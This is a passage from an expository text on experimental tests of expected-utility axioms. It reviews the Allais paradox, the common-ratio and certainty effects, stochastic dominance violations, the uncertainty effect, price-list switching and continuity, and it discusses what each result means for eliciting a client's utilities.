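and subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C requires

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100),

which is the opposite. The contradiction holds for any three utilities, so it doesn't help to assume that the person dreads getting nothing or has little use for a fifth fortune.

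Allais's other problem is the *common-ratio effect*. In a version by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and also between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Many people take the sure 3,000 but prefer the 20% chance of 4,000. If winning nothing has utility 0, their first choice requires u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). Their second requires 0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000), and multiplying by four gives 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), which again contradicts the first.

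This would mislead an adviser who used the standard gamble. Suppose the person is indifferent between a sure 3,000 and a 90% chance of 4,000, so the adviser gives 3,000 a utility of 0.9. Substitutability and reduction then imply that a 25% chance of 3,000 is as good as a 22.5% chance of 4,000, which is better than a 20% chance by monotonicity. The adviser would therefore recommend the 25% chance of 3,000, but the person prefers the 20% chance of 4,000.

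The calculation uses three axioms, and the choices alone don't show which one the person violates. Economists usually conclude that it is independence, but someone could obey substitutability whenever they see a lottery in stages and still choose this way because they don't reduce the stages to final probabilities.

### How common the violations are

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed data from 81 experiments in 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The same three economists then examined 143 designs from 39 articles on Allais's other problem, in Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), *How common is the common-ratio effect?* They counted an effect as present if the usual violation significantly outnumbered its reverse:

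| Result | Common-consequence designs | Common-ratio designs |
|---|---|---|
| Usual effect | 38 (47%) | 85 (59%) |
| Neither direction dominates | 27 (33%) | 43 (30%) |
| Reverse effect | 16 (20%) | 15 (10%) |

In one of the experiments in the middle row, 27% of the 44 participants violated independence in the usual direction and 25% in the reverse direction. Random answers would produce a similar split. Since more than half of the participants were inconsistent, the row doesn't show that people obeyed independence.

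Presentation greatly affects how often people make these violations. In 1989, the economist John Conlisk gave 236 people Allais's problem in its basic form, with hypothetical prizes in the millions of dollars; 44% made the usual violation and 7% the reverse. Another 212 people saw the same prizes and chances as a lottery in stages, and only 11% made the usual violation, while 17% made the reverse. Across all the experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that listing final probabilities, instead of showing stages or frequencies, raises the share of usual violations by 13.5 percentage points. If stages make people more consistent, part of the paradox may come from a failure of reduction. But stages may simply make it easier to see what the options have in common.

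The size of the prizes also matters. In a large Dutch study by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, 49% of a representative sample violated independence in one direction or the other when the prizes were hypothetical millions, compared with 26% when the prizes were real and went up to about $28. Among students in the laboratory, the rates were 36% and 8%. The usual effect is also more common when the middle prize is close to the top one, as with the 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds that Kahneman and Tversky used.

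The paradox tends to reverse when the riskier option splits the probability it takes from the middle prize evenly between the top prize and nothing. In Allais's problem, moving from A to B shifts 11 balls from the middle prize, ten to the top prize and one to nothing. In a 2013 experiment, Blavatskyy shifted 50% of the probability, 25% to each extreme. People chose between a sure middle prize and this lottery, and then between a 50% chance of the middle prize and a 25% chance of the top one. Of the 70 participants, 44% chose the riskier option in the first choice but not in the second, and only 4% did the opposite.

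This kind of fragility gives an adviser little reason to assume independence. Only about half of the people in that experiment chose consistently with expected utility, about the same as in Conlisk's basic version. The meta-study undermines the claim that violations always go in the direction Allais predicted, but it doesn't show that independence holds. Its estimates also compare studies that differ in several ways at once. For example, the prizes in experiments with huge prizes are almost always hypothetical.

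The common-ratio effect depends most on how far the experimenter scales down the probabilities. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that dividing them by 100 instead of four raises the share of violations in the usual direction by about 13 percentage points. Some of the effect may be response error. If 4,000 has utility 1 and 3,000 has utility 0.85, an 80% chance of 4,000 and a certain 3,000 differ by 0.05 in expected utility. After dividing both probabilities by four, they differ by only 0.0125, so mistakes are more likely in the second choice. Suppose everyone truly prefers the safer option both times, but 5% choose wrongly in the first question and 30% in the second. Then 28.5% of people will show the common-ratio effect and only 3.5% will show its reverse, even though everyone's preferences obey independence.

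### Raising the stakes

Allais chose enormous prizes because he thought certainty mattered most when the sums were large compared with a person's wealth. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) estimate that his prize of 100 million francs would be worth about $3.25 million today. Experimenters can't usually pay such amounts, and some economists have argued that people would follow expected utility if enough money were at stake.

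To test this, the researchers recruited 955 students in Nairobi, where their budget went further. They used Allais's probabilities, with prizes of either 100 and 500 Kenyan shillings or 10,000 and 50,000. The largest prize was worth about $400, or four to five months of a typical participant's income. Participants playing for real money made only one choice, between A and B or between C and D, while those with hypothetical prizes made both. If everyone obeyed independence, the safer option should be equally popular in both choices, apart from chance differences between groups. The table gives the percentage who took it:

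| Prizes | A over B | C over D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, low | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Real, high | 56 | 32 | 24 |
| Hypothetical, low | 28 | 11 | 17 |
| Hypothetical, high | 48 | 17 | 31 |

The gap more than doubled when the real prizes were 100 times as large, and the increase was statistically significant (p = 0.024). Response error is unlikely to explain this, because random mistakes push both percentages towards 50 and so would make the gap at high stakes look smaller than it is.

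The gap is also only a lower bound on the share of people who violate independence, because opposite violations cancel out. With high hypothetical prizes, 38% of participants made the usual violation and 8% made the reverse one, a total of 46%, but the gap was only 31 points.

These results are consistent with the meta-study of the Allais paradox, which also links larger prizes to more violations. They are harder to reconcile with the common-ratio study, in which Blavatskyy and colleagues report that larger real prizes reduce the effect, though that estimate is no longer statistically significant once they allow for similarities between experiments in the same country. The Nairobi experiment is stronger evidence because it assigned the stakes at random, although it covered only the common-consequence problem.

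The experiment also bears directly on elicitation, since advisers nearly always ask hypothetical questions about high-stakes decisions. On the whole, choices between high hypothetical prizes predicted choices between high real prizes better than choices between low real prizes did. People still underestimated their own caution, as only 17% said they would take C over D for high stakes, but 32% did so when the money was real.

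### Certainty

Kahneman and Tversky used the name *certainty effect* for Allais's explanation that people give extra weight to an outcome because it is certain. Option A loses this extra weight when it becomes C, as does the sure 3,000 when it becomes a 25% chance of 3,000.

Most experiments can't provide a fair test of this explanation because they use a sure prize that most people will take. In Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem, 80% of participants took the sure prize. Someone who takes it can show only the certainty effect or no effect. Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, therefore chose 45 lotteries spread evenly over all the ways to divide probability among $10, $20 and $30. For most people, some of these lotteries were better than a sure $20 and others were worse.

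In the main version, 118 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, compared a random selection of these lotteries with a sure $20. They also compared the same options after the experimenters had mixed each with a sure $10, leaving a 75%, 50% or 25% chance of getting the original option. For example, a 50% mixture turns the sure $20 into an even chance of $20 or $10. Independence requires the same preference before and after mixing.

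Preferences changed in 25% of these comparisons. They changed in 15% of cases when the person had first chosen the sure $20, but in 39% when the person had first chosen the lottery. The more common violation was therefore the *reverse certainty effect*, in which people take a risk when the alternative is certain but become more cautious when it isn't.

Jain and Nielsen checked whether response error could explain the difference. People are more likely to change their minds about options they find almost equally good, so the authors compared questions on which participants were about equally divided. The reverse effect remained more common. It also remained more common when they replaced the sure $20 with a lottery with a 90% chance of $20, and when they mixed the options with a lottery over all three prizes rather than with a sure $10.

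In an online replication with 95 people, the usual certainty effect was slightly more common than the reverse when one option was a sure $20. Preferences changed 29% of the time after a safe choice and 24% after a risky one. The authors suggest that people may have answered less carefully online. The prizes were also small and close together, and the Nairobi results suggest that certainty matters more when a lot is at stake. The experiment is good evidence that violations can go either way, but weaker evidence that the reverse effect is generally more common.

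### Aversion to getting nothing

In Allais's problem, option A is both the only certain option and the only one with no chance of getting nothing. In *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty or Aversion to Zero?*, Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) separated these two explanations by varying the prize on the 89 balls.

In the main experiment, both options paid the same prize on 89 of the 100 balls, and this shared prize took six values from $0 to $20. On the other 11 balls, the safer option paid $8, while the riskier one paid $10 on ten of them and nothing on the last. The safer option is certain only when the shared prize is $8, so a person who values certainty should choose it only then. But it rules out getting nothing whenever the shared prize is above $0, so a person who dislikes any chance of nothing should choose the riskier option only when the shared prize is $0.

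Of the 96 participants, 50 made choices consistent with expected utility, 13 followed the pattern for avoiding a zero payoff and none followed the pattern for certainty. Among the 153 participants in a version with Allais's large hypothetical prizes, 20% followed the pattern for avoiding a zero payoff and 7% the pattern for certainty.

The researchers then replaced zero with $1. Excluding people who said they were indifferent, this cut the share whose choices fit an aversion to getting nothing from 14% to 3% in the main experiment. In a common-ratio test with 198 participants, 13% made the usual violation and 7% made the reverse one when the worst prize was zero. When the worst prize was $1, 11% made each violation. But when the same people answered a common-consequence problem, the usual violation was slightly more common with $1 than with zero.

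A very low utility for winning nothing can't explain these results, because the contradiction at the start of this section holds for any value of u(0). The person's choice depends on whether one option removes any chance of winning nothing. When the 89 balls pay zero, both options will probably pay nothing, and an extra 1% chance of that may seem unimportant. When the safer option guarantees a prize, the same 1% looks much worse.

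Aversion to winning nothing may explain part of the Allais paradox, but it can't explain violations of substitutability in general. The lowest prize in Jain and Nielsen's main experiment was $10, and preferences still changed in a quarter of the comparisons. When they lowered all the prizes by $10, so that the worst was zero, the reverse certainty effect was still more common than the usual certainty effect.

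### Violations in a wider range of choices

Allais designed his questions to expose violations of independence, so the answers are weak evidence of how much independence matters in ordinary decisions. In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to investing to test all the axioms together. In each of 50 rounds, 168 students divided a budget among three assets with different prices. Only one asset, picked at random with equal probability, then paid out.

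A person's choices may contradict one another. For example, they may choose one bundle when a second was affordable, and later choose the second when they could have had the first and money left over. The researchers measured how far they would have to shrink all the budgets to remove every contradiction. A score of 0.95 means that the person wasted up to 5% of the budget by choosing inconsistently. They calculated this score under three increasingly strict requirements:

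| Requirement | Participants scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Some utility function over bundles fits the choices | 63% |
| The function also respects first-order stochastic dominance | 28% |
| The function is an expected utility | 16% |

For 85% of participants, the first two requirements together lowered the score by more than adding independence did. Dembo and colleagues conclude that theories that relax only independence, as most alternatives to expected utility do, fail to address the larger problem.

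The result isn't simply due to a weak test. In an earlier draft, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who obeyed dominance but overweighted bad outcomes, and none scored above 0.95 for expected utility. A similar task with two assets and 956 participants gave the same overall pattern.

This doesn't establish that independence is nearly harmless, though. The score depends on a person's most serious inconsistencies, so someone who already wastes 20% of the budget could also break independence in ways that waste less without lowering the score further. The task also gives each asset a one-in-three chance throughout, so it can't test the effect of scaling down probabilities or adding a 1% risk. Allais's problems depend on those changes, which also occur in many medical decisions.

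In many real decisions, people don't know the probabilities. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found that choices with unknown probabilities were as consistent with expected utility as choices with known probabilities.

### Paying for one choice at random

Experimenters often ask participants many questions and then pay them for one chosen at random. This keeps costs down and prevents earlier winnings from affecting later choices. In a test of independence, however, this payment rule works properly only if participants obey a form of the axiom being tested.

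Suppose a participant answers both common-ratio questions, and a coin toss decides which one counts. If they choose the sure 3,000 in the first question, they really get only a 50% chance of receiving it. Their two answers together determine one lottery:

| Answers | Chance of 3,000 | Chance of 4,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 3,000; 25% chance of 3,000 | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Sure 3,000; 20% chance of 4,000 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
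| 80% chance of 4,000; 25% chance of 3,000 | 12.5% | 40% | 47.5% |
| 80% chance of 4,000; 20% chance of 4,000 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

None of these lotteries is certain to pay anything. A person who values certainty may therefore answer the first question differently than if it were the only one. This can't happen if they obey independence, because the other question contributes the same possible prizes however they answer the first.

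The method can still work if people consider each question separately rather than combining them into one lottery. Jain and Nielsen, who paid for one of 68 choices, acknowledge that they rely on this. They assume that participants obey independence for multi-stage lotteries. Under that assumption, participants who also obeyed reduction would obey the kind of independence that the experiment tests. Participants often violated it, so the payment rule is consistent with the results only if people sometimes violate reduction. Jain and Nielsen cite earlier experiments in which the payment rule made no difference to the number of violations.

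Gneezy and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each person who played for real money a single choice, so they could compare only groups and couldn't tell which individuals violated the axiom. Hypothetical questions also avoid the problem, but the experimenter has to trust that people would do what they say.

### What this means for elicitation

The standard gamble always compares a sure outcome with a lottery, and researchers have reported many of these violations in such comparisons. The sure outcome is also the only option that rules out the worst result, so both a preference for certainty and an aversion to the worst result could raise its measured utility. The reverse certainty effect would lower it, so an adviser can't correct the answers by always adjusting them in the same direction.

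One alternative is to compare lotteries with other lotteries. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger did this in *Uncertainty Equivalents* (2011) and found that expected utility performs well away from certainty but fails near it for about 40% of people. In Jain and Nielsen's results, however, more than three-quarters of the inconsistent patterns of answers across all four versions of a question included a conflict between versions with no sure option. Removing certainty from the questions may therefore help, but it does not guarantee consistent answers.

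An adviser can also measure the same utility in two ways. The patient in the earlier example was indifferent between mild disability and a 95% chance of full recovery, with death otherwise. The adviser could then offer her a 25% chance of mild disability, again with death otherwise, and ask what chance of full recovery would be equally good. The axioms predict 23.75%. If she says 22.5%, her answer implies that mild disability has a utility of 0.90, not 0.95.

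That difference would change the advice from treatment A to treatment B, because the two treatments have equal expected utility when mild disability has a utility of 0.925. The adviser could show her the conflict and let her reconsider, though she may stand by both answers. Neither question closely matches her decision, because treatment A has an uncertain result but, like the sure outcome in the standard gamble, carries no risk of death.

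## Choice experiments on monotonicity

Few people prefer a 30% chance of a prize to a 60% chance of it when they see both options together. Experimenters have therefore looked for violations of monotonicity where the better option is harder to recognize. Most people choose the worse of two lotteries if the experimenter divides up the prizes in a certain way, and some offer less for a lottery than for its worst prize.

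### From monotonicity to dominance

The axiom covers only lotteries over the same two outcomes. For lotteries with more outcomes, the corresponding principle is first-order stochastic dominance, which compares the chances of reaching each level of outcome. With only two outcomes, the principles coincide. With more, dominance needs further assumptions. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, use three:

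- Outcome monotonicity: raising one prize and leaving everything else alone improves a lottery.
- Coalescing: merging two branches that give the same prize, or splitting one branch into two, makes a lottery neither better nor worse.
- Transitivity, which links the steps.

The monotonicity axiom follows from the same assumptions. In a lottery with a 30% chance of a prize, the 70% chance of nothing can be split into a 30% branch and a 40% branch. Putting the prize in the new 30% branch improves the lottery. Merging the two branches that now give the prize yields a 60% chance of winning it, so a 60% chance is better than a 30% chance.

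Coalescing is closely related to reduction. Anyone who defines a lottery by its final probabilities implicitly assumes coalescing, because a 10% chance of $12 is then the same as two separate 5% chances of $12.

### Birnbaum's recipe

In 1997, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum published a recipe for making people violate dominance. It starts from a gamble with a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12. To improve it slightly, split the 10% branch in half and raise one of the halves to $14. To make the original slightly worse instead, split the 90% branch into 85% and 5%, and lower the prize on the 5% branch to $90. This gives two new gambles:

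- Improved: 90% chance of $96, 5% chance of $14, 5% chance of $12.
- Worsened: 85% chance of $96, 5% chance of $90, 10% chance of $12.

The improved gamble dominates the worsened one:

| Chance of winning at least | $12 | $14 | $90 | $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved gamble | 100% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Worsened gamble | 100% | 90% | 90% | 85% |

When Birnbaum and Navarrete offered this choice to 100 undergraduates, 73 chose the dominated gamble. Across four versions with different numbers, the students chose the dominated gamble 70% of the time. Careless guessing can't explain these results. It would produce a rate of 50%, and only about six students would choose the dominated gamble all four times, whereas 41 did.

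The students also stated how much they would pay to receive their chosen gamble instead of the other one. On average, they offered about $8 for the worsened gamble. Choosing it lowers the average payoff by only $0.40, from $87.70 for the improved gamble to $87.30.

In 12 other, simpler choices, one gamble was better only because it had a higher prize or a larger chance of the better prize, and the same students chose the worse gamble just 4% of the time. They therefore came close to obeying the axiom itself, but they violated dominance in most of the choices that followed the recipe.

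Birnbaum had predicted this from a model in which each branch of a gamble gets a weight that rises less than proportionally with its probability. In one version, the weight depends on the probability raised to the power 0.6, so a 10% branch counts for about 0.25, but two 5% branches together count for about 0.33. Splitting the low-prize branch therefore gives low prizes more weight, which more than offsets the extra $2. Splitting the high-prize branch gives high prizes more weight, which more than offsets the loss of $6. Under the model, the improved gamble was worth about $57 and the worsened one about $63.

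Neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 revision of prospect theory, can explain the result. Cumulative prospect theory allows for probability weighting, but it applies the weights to the chance of winning a given amount or more, so it always satisfies dominance. An adviser who uses it to correct people's answers would still be assuming that they don't violate dominance.

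### Showing the gambles in matching branches

More splitting can undo the effect. The table below shows the same two gambles, with their branches divided so that the probabilities match:

| Chance | Improved gamble | Worsened gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | $96 | $96 |
| 5% | $96 | $90 |
| 5% | $14 | $12 |
| 5% | $12 | $12 |

The improved gamble is now at least as good in every row. *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory in gambles* (Birnbaum, 2004) compared the two presentations in four studies with 3,440 people, a few of whom played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Participants chose the dominated gamble 64.3% of the time in the original form and 12.2% with matching branches. Most people therefore obey outcome monotonicity when they can see it applies, and their violations in the original form come mainly from coalescing.

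Other changes to the display made much less difference. Birnbaum tried pie charts, counts of tickets and lists of 20 equally likely prizes, and in every format most people chose the dominated gamble in at least one of the two test problems. One group saw, for each prize, the chance of winning that amount or more, which nearly states the definition of dominance. Their violation rates in the two problems were 80% and 86%, compared with 59% and 65% for the group that saw ordinary probabilities.

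Birnbaum's studies also help explain an earlier result. In 1986, Tversky and Kahneman found that 58% of people chose a dominated gamble. They attributed this to the colours of the marbles that decided the prizes, which made different events look alike. But they had changed the colours and the splitting together. When Birnbaum varied them separately, matching the colours had almost no effect.

The result matters to anyone who describes options to a client. If Birnbaum's model is right, listing four serious side effects separately in a leaflet will make a treatment look worse than giving their combined risk. Using matching branches for both options is a reasonable remedy. Bell and colleagues did this in their urn for Ms Jones, where they labelled every ball for both treatments.

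### Teaching people to split

If people violate dominance because they don't see that the two presentations are equivalent, showing them the equivalence should reduce violations. When Birnbaum and two other psychologists discussed this in 2010, some of them expected a short lesson to work well, while Birnbaum suspected that it might take a graduate course. *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum, 2025) reports the eventual test.

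In the first experiment, people saw an animation that switched between the original form of the gambles and the one with matching branches. They had to switch at least six times and compare the gambles ticket by ticket. Before this lesson, about 70% chose the dominated gamble, compared with 18% of a separate group who saw matching branches from the start. Afterward, the rate was only 11 percentage points lower, because 24% of participants changed from the worse gamble to the better one and 13% changed the other way.

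A second experiment, with 1,998 people, tested several explanations for this disappointing result:

- Practice alone did not produce the improvement. A control group that waited 20 seconds instead of taking the lesson did not improve.
- Response error did not account for the violations. By asking the same question twice, the researchers could estimate how many people truly preferred the dominated gamble. They put the figure at 72% without the lesson and 63% with it.
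- Few people were indifferent. When participants could say so, only 17 of 401 did before the lesson.
- Loyalty to an earlier answer made little difference. People who took the lesson before making any choice did about as badly as the others.

The researchers also asked one group which gamble was more likely to give a better outcome. Nearly everyone named the gamble they preferred, so most of those who violated dominance apparently didn't realise they were choosing the worse one. However, some people may have thought they were being asked which gamble was better overall. Almost half of the group got the likelihood question wrong in a practice example where one gamble was more likely to give the better prize but had a lower average payout.

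Even so, the results suggest that these choices are mistakes rather than considered preferences. An adviser has good reason to point out the dominance, but explaining splitting is unlikely to prevent the same mistake next time. Changing how the options are displayed is much more effective.

### Violations when the dominance is obvious

A few people violate dominance even when the comparison is easy. In 2023, Birnbaum reported an experiment in which 22 people answered each question 60 times. Five of them chose an obviously dominated option more than half the time, and two did so every time.

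A larger follow-up with 220 undergraduates used gambles that depended on whether a marble was red, white or blue. One question offered a choice between a sure $8 and a gamble that paid $10, $9 or $8. The gamble couldn't pay less than $8, yet students chose the sure $8 in 25% of their answers. Some of these answers were slips, but if they all had been, about 14 students would have chosen the sure $8 both times the question appeared, and 34 did. After allowing for response error, Birnbaum estimated that 18% of students truly preferred the sure $8. Across four such questions, the estimates ranged from 4% to 18%.

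Most of the violations came from students who usually took the safer option in other questions. The estimated violation rate for the sure $8 was 45% among these 89 students and about 3% among the rest. Birnbaum suspects that the experiment encouraged this. Nearly every question paired a safe option with a riskier one, so a cautious person could save effort by looking for the safe option and ignoring the details.

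The standard gamble could encourage the same shortcut, since every question pairs a sure outcome with a gamble. Someone who always takes the sure outcome would appear extremely cautious, but they might not have considered the probabilities.

### Pricing a lottery below its worst prize

Gneezy, List and Wu (2006), in *The uncertainty effect*, found a violation that seems even harder to defend. They asked some people how much they would pay for a $50 bookshop gift certificate, and others how much they would pay for a lottery with equal chances of winning that certificate or a $100 one. Moon (2015), in *Paying for What You'll Like?*, reports average offers of about $38 for the certificate and $28 for the lottery. Gneezy, List and Wu found the same pattern in other tasks, including some with real money.

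Any sensible price for this lottery should lie between the prices of its two prizes. Expected utility and prospect theory both imply this, however cautious the person is. If an adviser treated both averages as one client's answers, no utility function would fit them.

The most obvious explanation is that people misunderstood the lottery, perhaps thinking that they had a 50% chance of each certificate separately and so might win nothing. The psychologists Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen found that the effect disappeared when they excluded people who failed a comprehension question. Simonsohn (2008) disagreed in *Direct-Risk-Aversion*. According to Moon's review, 92% of the people in his experiment correctly identified the lottery's lowest prize and none thought it was zero, but the effect remained among those who answered correctly. Simonsohn concluded that people dislike uncertainty itself.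 He found that participants valued lotteries at 66% of their worst outcome and that at least 62% of participants showed the effect.

Attempts to repeat the experiment have produced conflicting results. Rydval, Ortmann and colleagues (2009), in *How certain is the uncertainty effect?*, used a physical lottery and gave participants full information about the prizes. In all three tasks, participants offered significantly more for the lottery than other participants offered for its worst prize. But Rydval and colleagues also replaced the open question about price with a list of prices to accept or reject, so it is unclear which change mattered.

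George Newman and Daniel Mochon, however, found the effect even when both prizes were worth the same. People offered about $40 for a $50 gift certificate from either of two bookshops, but only $14 for a lottery that would give them one of the two certificates. Disappointment at missing the larger prize can't explain this result. A dislike of uncertainty could explain it, but so could suspicion about why anyone would sell a gift certificate this way.

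Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2016), in *When Risk is Weird*, tested the second possibility by making the purchase strange without making it risky. They asked about a $50 gift card inside a locked box that people would have to pay to open. The average offers were as follows:

| Purchase | Hypothetical offer | Offer with real money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| $50 card, sold normally | $43.50 | $38.70 |
| $50 card in a locked box | $29.44 | $30.47 |
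| $50 or $100 card in a locked box, equal chances | $25.23 | $39.24 |

In the hypothetical version, the box alone accounted for $14 of the $18 drop in the average offer. When some participants actually had to buy, people offered about as much for the risky box as for an ordinary $50 card. They were still cautious, but their average offer no longer fell below the value of the worst prize. Simonsohn, who had earlier blamed a dislike of risk, now attributed most or all of the effect to unexplained features of the purchase.

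The form of the answer may matter too. In seven studies, Moon and Nelson (2015), in *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty*, found the effect when people named a price, but not when they rated how much they would enjoy the lottery, said how long they would wait for it or chose between options. Methods based on choices may still be affected, because other studies have found the effect in choices. Gneezy, List and Wu had found it when people chose between the lottery and $25 in cash, and Ahler and Sood (2023) found it again in *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?* In their first survey, 36.5% of people chose the cash over a $50 gift card, but 61.5% chose it over a lottery between a $50 card and a $100 card.

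Small changes in wording greatly reduced the effect. When Ahler and Sood added a sentence saying the lottery guaranteed at least a $50 card, the share taking the cash fell from 61.5% to 44.7%. In a second survey, 24% took the cash over the $50 card and 40% took it over the lottery. When they described the lottery in terms of 100 players, of whom 50 would win each card, only 21% took the cash.

The effect reversed when the bonuses were real. 64% chose cash over the sure gift card, and 48% chose cash over the lottery. But the bonuses were tiny, with a cash option of 25 cents, and a coin toss replaced the earlier description of the lottery, so the payments may not be the reason for the reversal.

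Together, the experiments give an adviser more reason to distrust open questions about price than to conclude that clients would reject a lottery they knew was better. If a client's certainty equivalent for a lottery is below the value of its worst prize, the client may have misunderstood the question or found it suspicious. The adviser can detect this discrepancy only by also asking the client to value the worst prize.

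### Several switches in a price list

Many experimenters measure attitudes to risk with a *price list*, a table of choices in which one option improves from row to row. For example, each row might offer a sure $50 or a chance of $100, with the chance rising down the table. As in the standard gamble, a person who obeys the axioms should switch options at most once.

Switching back can amount to choosing a dominated lottery. Suppose someone takes a 60% chance of $100 over a sure $50, but takes the sure $50 over an 80% chance of $100. If a coin toss decides which row counts, the two answers together give a 50% chance of $50, a 30% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of nothing. Swapping the answers would keep the 50% chance of $50 but raise the chance of $100 to 40% and cut the chance of nothing to 10%.

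How often people violate monotonicity depends on the task. In a single experiment published in 2022, Friedman, Habib, James and Williams gave 142 students several common tasks. In some tasks, the students chose between two lotteries in each of six rows. In others, they divided a budget between two assets, only one of which would pay out. Buying less of the cheaper asset is a dominated choice if that asset is at least as likely to pay. For example, if two equally likely assets cost $0.40 and $0.60 a unit, buying 7.5 units of the cheaper one and 15 of the other costs $12. Swapping the quantities gives the same chances of the same payouts for $10.50.

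The rates for the 140 students in the analysis were as follows:

| Task | Opportunities for a dominated choice | Actual rate | Rate if choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-row list in words | 280 | 8% | 90% |
| The same kind of list, shown as dots on a graph | 140 | 15% | 90% |
| Choosing a point on a budget line | 1,960 | 13% | 39% |
| Buying assets with sliders, with the option to keep cash | 1,278 | 10% | 39% |
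| Buying assets with sliders, without that option | 1,247 | 11% | 39% |

The actual violation rates look similar, but each list counts as one opportunity for a violation, and someone answering at random would almost always switch back somewhere in the list. Students therefore did best, compared with random choice, on the list in words. Most violations in the budget tasks were minor, such as clicking slightly to the wrong side of a safe, equal split. Only about 1% of choices in those tasks were serious violations.

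This result is more favourable to monotonicity than that of Dembo and colleagues' budget experiment, in which students' choices violated dominance more than independence. The students had to compare three assets, and a few bad choices could greatly lower a student's score.

Better instructions can prevent some multiple switching in choice lists. In one experiment, emphasising how the payment rule worked cut the share of people who switched more than once from 13.3% to 2.3% in one format and from 25.8% to 6.7% in another. But some multiple switching seems to reflect more than inattention. Chew, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple-switching behavior in choice-list elicitation of risk preference*, distinguish regular from irregular switching patterns and find that people with more irregular patterns are more likely to violate dominance.

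The list format may also make people look more consistent than they are. Brown and Healy, in *Separated Decisions*, found more multiple switching when they showed people the rows in random order on separate screens than when they showed them as a list. They argue that the list distorts answers when only one row counts for payment, and that the extra inconsistency on separate screens reflects people's real preferences. Computer programs that ask one question at a time may therefore get more inconsistent answers, because users can't see their earlier answers lined up in order.

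People may not have a precise switching point. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) let people choose either option in each row or leave the choice to chance. Most people left it to chance in most of the questions, often over a wide range of values. If they have to pick one option in every row, such people may switch back and forth across that range. An adviser who reports a single number for them overstates how definite their preferences are.

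### What a wrong answer does to a halving search

Researchers can see when someone switches back on a price list, but not in a search that halves the interval after each answer. The search never returns to the part it has ruled out, so some single switching probability will fit all of a person's answers, whatever they are.

For the patient in the earlier example, mild disability is exactly as good as a 95% chance of full recovery, with death otherwise. She is first asked whether she would accept a gamble with a 50% chance of full recovery. If she accepts by mistake, the search is limited to probabilities below 50%. She then correctly refuses a 25% chance, a 37.5% chance and every later gamble. After seven questions, the search puts the utility of mild disability between 0.492 and 0.5, an interval as narrow as correct answers would have produced, although the true value is 0.95.

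With a utility of 0.5 for mild disability, treatment A would score at most 0.77, and the adviser would recommend treatment B, which scores 0.94. A single mistake in any of the first three questions would change the advice in this way, but one in any of the last four wouldn't, because by then the search has ruled out all the values low enough to change it.

If she had a 5% chance of answering each question wrongly, she would have a 14% chance of making at least one mistake in the first three. The risk from slips may be lower, because the early gambles are much worse for her than mild disability and should be easy to refuse. But a misunderstanding or a shortcut could affect every answer. If she always took the sure outcome, the search would give mild disability a utility above 0.992, close to the result for a patient who accepts no risk of death.

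The adviser can uncover either problem only by asking questions outside the final interval. In the example with the early mistake, offering her a 75% chance of full recovery would be enough, because she would refuse, which contradicts a utility of 0.5. To check whether she is taking the sure outcome automatically, the adviser could offer her mild disability or a "gamble" with a 100% chance of full recovery.

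## Surveys in which people refuse to trade: the evidence on continuity

A well-known objection to continuity uses an example from the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce. Most people prefer two dollars to one dollar, and one dollar to death. Continuity implies that some gamble between two dollars and death is exactly as good as a sure dollar. Monotonicity then implies that any smaller risk of death is worth taking for the second dollar, which many people find absurd.

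The usual reply is that people take such risks every day. In *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give the examples of crossing a busy street to hunt for a bargain and driving without a seat belt. They don't think this settles the matter, because it shows only that many people accept the risk. If continuity is a requirement of rationality, then refusing the risk however small it gets must be unreasonable. Someone who always refused would forgo a lot of money over the years to avoid a total risk that might still be tiny, but they reply that a refusal may be reasonable in a single case even if it would make a bad general policy.

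They also correct an argument by the philosopher Larry Temkin that makes refusal harder to defend. Temkin imagines a series of yearly incomes that starts above a million dollars and falls one dollar at a time to nothing. It seems reasonable to risk losing one dollar for a good enough chance of gaining one. Take five neighbouring incomes, a to e, and suppose that b is as good as a coin toss between a and c, c is as good as a toss between b and d, and d is as good as a toss between c and e. By substitutability, the toss for c can replace c in the first gamble, and the toss for d can then replace d. So b is as good as a lottery that gives e one time in eight and never pays more than a. With a long enough series, the same steps lead to a lottery that risks ruin for at most one extra dollar.

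Anyone who rejects that lottery must therefore reject substitutability, transitivity or one of the small gambles. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that one of the small gambles should be rejected. The argument is weaker for Luce's example, because it is unclear what series of small steps would lead from one dollar to death.

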